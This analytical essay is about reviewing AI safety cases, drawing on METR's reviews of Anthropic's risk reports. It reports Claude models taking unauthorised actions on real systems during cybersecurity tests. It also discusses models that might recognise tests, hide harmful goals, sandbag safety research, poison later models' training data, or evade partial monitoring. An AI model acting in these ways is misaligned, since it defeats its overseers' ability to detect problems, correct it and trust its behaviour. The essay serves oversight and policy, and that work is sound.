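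Extra evidence for a single subclaim, however, helps only if it can be right when the existing evidence is wrong. If there is a 10% chance that unsafe versions recognise the practice network and behave well, no number of further tests on that network can reduce the chance of being misled below 10%.

### How to review the case

A reviewer can start by listing *defeaters*, which are reasons that, if true, would undermine a step of the argument. METR did much the same in early 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had argued that the risk of the model's own actions contributing to a later catastrophe was "very low but not negligible". METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agreed with this conclusion but found several of the subclaims weak.

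One weak point was the survey of 16 employees that Anthropic mainly relied on to argue that Opus 4.6 couldn't replace an entry-level researcher. In the end, none of them thought that better tools could get it there within three months. But METR pointed out that three had first called it likely and two had thought it was already possible. All five changed their answers after someone followed up with them. They may have had good reasons, or they may have felt pressured.

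Once the reviewer has a list of defeaters, she should ask what evidence would settle each one. METR asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions. After Anthropic revised its report, METR removed two significant objections and six minor ones from its review. The remaining objections show the regulator where the argument could fail.

The reviewer also has to check whether different pieces of evidence depend on the same hidden assumption. Anthropic had considered eight ways Opus 4.6 could do serious damage, and argued that each added little risk. METR noticed that three of these arguments relied on the same assessment of the model's goals and behaviour. The three were about the model quietly underperforming in safety research, poisoning the training data of later models, and sabotaging decisions in major governments. METR doubted that the assessment was sensitive enough, partly because the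 model might recognise artificial scenarios. It was "uncertain" whether the model could hide bad goals from the assessment. If the model could, all three arguments would be weaker.

Finally, she should ask which member the evidence covers least well. Among the 400 versions, it might be the one with the strangest training data, or the one whose users' requests least resemble the task bank. In Anthropic's report, it was a model that didn't exist yet, because Anthropic claimed that "any model trained under our current standard practices in the near future" was relatively unlikely to have dangerous, coherent goals of its own. METR accepted this claim but thought Opus 4.6 might differ so much from Opus 4.5 in scale and training that the older model's good behaviour offered no strong assurance about the newer one. It only "mostly" agreed that the risk was also low for the other models within the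 report's scope.

A reviewer may accept a conclusion but not the argument for it, so she should give a verdict on each. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which concerned a different report from February, METR said that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low.

The regulator should find out what the reviewer saw and who could block publication. For the Opus 4.6 review, METR received an unredacted report, but Anthropic could veto publication. METR was free to say that a review was under way, so a veto could not have gone unnoticed. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes a lighter review for METR, based only on Anthropic's internal version of the August 2026 report. Anthropic again had a veto and the right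 to redact, though it redacted nothing. A reviewer who reads only the developer's report can find gaps in the argument but is unlikely to discover facts that the developer overlooked or left out.

### What a record of use can show

METR said it would have been less confident about Opus 4.6 if the public hadn't already used the model for weeks without a major incident. Real use can expose a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test, and customers try things that testers wouldn't think of.

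How much this evidence is worth depends on whether anyone would have noticed an incident. Let $a$ be the probability that a dangerous model would have caused an incident by now, and $d$ the probability that someone would have noticed it. If a safe model causes no incidents, the likelihood ratio for a clean record is

$$\Lambda = 1 - ad.$$

Suppose the regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, and a 50% chance that a dangerous model would have caused an incident by now. If people notice every incident, a clean record lowers her estimate of the danger from 10% to about 5%. If they notice only one in five, a clean record lowers her estimate only to about 9%.

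Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that Claude models had taken unauthorised actions on real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The office of US Representative Casar (2026) complained in a letter that Anthropic began reviewing its test transcripts only on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The letter added that nothing in Anthropic's response suggested its own systems would ever have caught the problem.

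Even that review was incomplete. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and missed some in which the model also had internet access. In August it found another incident among the missed transcripts, which dated from January and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. METR had reviewed the model between the incident and its discovery. METR's remark was about public use, so an incident in a test doesn't make it false. But in March the model's record looked cleaner than it was, because nobody had yet found the January transcript.

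Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed, and the search found no further incidents of similar or worse severity. This is much better evidence than months in which nobody looked for incidents, although Claude might miss the same problems when reviewing a transcript as it would when acting. METR had recommended using several different models for important reviews.

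METR also wanted Anthropic to monitor close to 100% of its internal use of Claude Code, a programming tool, instead of 10%. If monitoring covers a random 10% of sessions, there must be 29 separate incidents for a 95% chance that at least one is monitored, which is too many for a developer worried about a single catastrophic action.

A model could also behave well for as long as it expects to be caught misbehaving. Anthropic concedes that such a model might do nothing harmful, or nothing that people would notice, for many months after release. Anthropic considers this very unlikely in current models, because it would expect earlier models to have made clumsier attempts. That seems reasonable, but it depends on Anthropic noticing such attempts.

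The total amount of use across a class can be misleading. Suppose the company's service has handled ten million conversations without a known incident, but the least used of the 400 versions has handled only 200 of them. By the rule of three, that version could still fail in up to 1.5% of conversations, 15 times the company's limit. Even that estimate assumes that someone would have noticed a failure. The company should therefore report how much each version has been used and explain how it looked for incidents.

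### Is testing at the end enough?

Engineers have used safety cases formally since 1965, when Britain's nuclear industry adopted them. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, complain that AI researchers have borrowed the idea without enough of its method. In their view, the usual safety case for an AI model amounts to saying that the model is safe to release because the developer tested it and found nothing wrong. They argue that an aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, rather than because it didn't crash in testing.

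They want the safety case to begin before training, with decisions such as which data to leave out, and to continue until the developer retires the model. Otherwise it may become what engineers call "paper safety", a document that approves a decision someone has already made. They also object to a published example that uses test evidence to support the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, without an argument connecting the two. The company would make the same mistake if it wrote "all 400 versions passed, so none is dangerous". It needs to explain why the tasks represent the harm and why an unsafe version would have failed them.

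Clymer and colleagues had anticipated part of this criticism. They focused on deployment decisions but said developers could adapt their framework to decisions about whether to continue training. Feakins and colleagues answer that this still separates stages that affect one another. But Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, had already proposed safety cases for development as well as deployment, and they count design, training, fine-tuning and adding safeguards as development. So the criticism applies more to how people have used safety cases for AI than to what a safety case can include.

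This criticism applies especially well to claims about classes, because the company's main evidence about version 401 is the process that will produce it. Checking each customer's data and limiting how much the weights can change would strengthen that evidence.

The comparison with aircraft is limited because developers can't yet predict the effects of a change in training as well as engineers can predict the effects of a change in design. Until developers can, a careful process is a reason to expect good test results, but the company still has to run the tests.

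### A safety case for a training run

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring a safety case before a frontier training run continues. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May, covers models the company has deployed externally and, in some cases, internally. The proposal would require the safety case earlier, before the model is finished.

The class would be every model the run may produce, including *checkpoints*, the copies that developers save along the way. Most of these models don't exist yet when the developer has to make its case, so it can't test them, and it probably can't say much about the final model.

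A developer can make a smaller claim by dividing the training run into stages. Suppose the current checkpoint can complete 20% of the break-in tasks, the limit is 50%, and in previous runs the score never rose by more than 10 points in one stage. The developer can then argue that every checkpoint before the next review will stay at or below 30%. Once a checkpoint scores 40%, the next stage could reach the limit, so the developer has to shorten the stages or contain the model better.

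This argument fails if the model improves suddenly. Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 lists as a limitation the possibility that capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale". A safety case for a training run should therefore rely partly on the model's surroundings. For example, a proof that the program around the model can't open an internet connection would cover every checkpoint.

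### What should reopen the claim

The company's claim lapses after six months anyway, but some events should make the regulator stop relying on it sooner:

| Event | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| A new member | A new customer orders version 401 | Test it before adding it to a new list |
| A stronger elicitation method | A researcher publishes a jailbreak or a better scaffold | Try it on every version |
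| An incident in a similar model | Another company's model attacks a real network during a test | Look for the same fault in all 400 versions |
| A change of use | The law firm asks for a web browser | Repeat the assessment in the new setting |

The firm can reopen the claim without repeating the whole census. If a new jailbreak works on half of all tasks, 20 trials on a vulnerable version will miss it only about once in a million times, so the firm can check all 400 versions with 8,000 trials instead of four million. A jailbreak that works less often needs more trials, but the firm at least knows which jailbreak to test for.

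A developer can easily miss changes in how its model is used, because others may make them. METR thought Anthropic should make its argument about Opus 4.6 explicitly conditional on no other major AI developer using a Claude model at scale. Such a developer might have weaker safeguards, which would give the model more opportunities for sabotage. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 from the previous summer had included this condition, but the report on Opus 4.6 didn't. If a condition like this isn't written down, nobody is responsible for checking whether it still holds.

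The company should also decide in advance which results would make it withdraw the claim. METR observed that Anthropic had never said how often, or in what way, Opus 4.6 would have to misbehave for Anthropic to conclude that the model had dangerous goals. Without such a standard, a company may be tempted to explain away each new incident separately. A reproducible failure rate above 1 in 1,000 in any one of the 400 versions refutes the claim. The company could later make a new claim about the other 399, but only after checking whether they share the fault.

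While the company investigates, someone has to decide whether customers can keep using the service. The Code allows six months to replace an unsafe reference model, which would be far too long if a jailbreak already worked on most tasks. A better rule would suspend the affected versions at once and give the company a few days to show that the others are unaffected. The reviewer also needs to update its opinion. In a post about its review of the section on automated research, METR (2026) promised to publish a new version of the review if Anthropic's changes to the report materially affected METR's opinions.

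### How Anthropic raised its estimate

Anthropic has revised its view of this kind of risk several times, and its definition of the risk has varied slightly. It first published a pilot report on Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, 2025). After its report on Opus 4.6, it published the *Alignment Risk Update* (Anthropic, 2026) in April in response to a more capable model.

| Date | Main models | Anthropic's rating |
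|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Very low, but not completely negligible |
| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than before |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and "Model 2" | Low |

Model 2 is an internal model that Anthropic doesn't plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

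The August report illustrates the four subclaims. For the class, Anthropic concentrates on the two strongest models and covers the others in a separate section. For the harm, it argues that its list of eight pathways is sufficient. To connect the evidence to the models, it makes several further claims based on experience with earlier models, deliberate attempts to train bad models, and tests of the models themselves. To deal with change, the report gives a coverage date of 15 July 2026.

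Anthropic divides the risk from these pathways into three parts: misalignment that it already knows about, unknown misalignment that would appear in many situations, and unknown misalignment that would appear only in a few. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, explains that it breaks each part down further, into the probability $p$ that the misalignment occurs, the harm $h$ it would then be expected to cause, and the fraction $u$ of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. The total is

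$$R = p_1h_1u_1 + p_2h_2u_2 + p_3h_3u_3.$$

The formula is correct by definition, but Anthropic's estimates of its terms depend on the same assumption. Anthropic's first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to get round the company's oversight without anyone noticing. If that is wrong, unknown misalignment is more likely than it seems, and safeguards are less likely to stop it. If $p_2$ is really ten times Anthropic's estimate and $u_2$ is five times, that part of the risk is fifty times as large as Anthropic thought. Anthropic acknowledges in the report that many of its other claims would fail if the one about covert capabilities did.

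Anthropic attributed the higher rating to "recent incident disclosures related to model behavior in cybersecurity evaluations", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic added that its arguments "likely still support" a rating of "very low". So it had become less sure of its arguments without deciding that any particular one was wrong.

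Raising the rating was the right response. Several of the arguments have the form "if something were badly wrong, we would have seen signs of it", and Anthropic had just learned that it could miss incidents for months. Mowshowitz asks whether the company can be sure it would notice. The statement that the arguments probably still support "very low" shouldn't reassure a regulator much, because they depend on Anthropic's ability to notice problems, which the incidents called into question.

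Mowshowitz also noticed that the total risk could hardly have been "very low" in any case. Anthropic rates the risk from deliberately created misalignment as "low", and a total can't be smaller than one of its parts. A reviewer could have found this by comparing the ratings, without access to the models.
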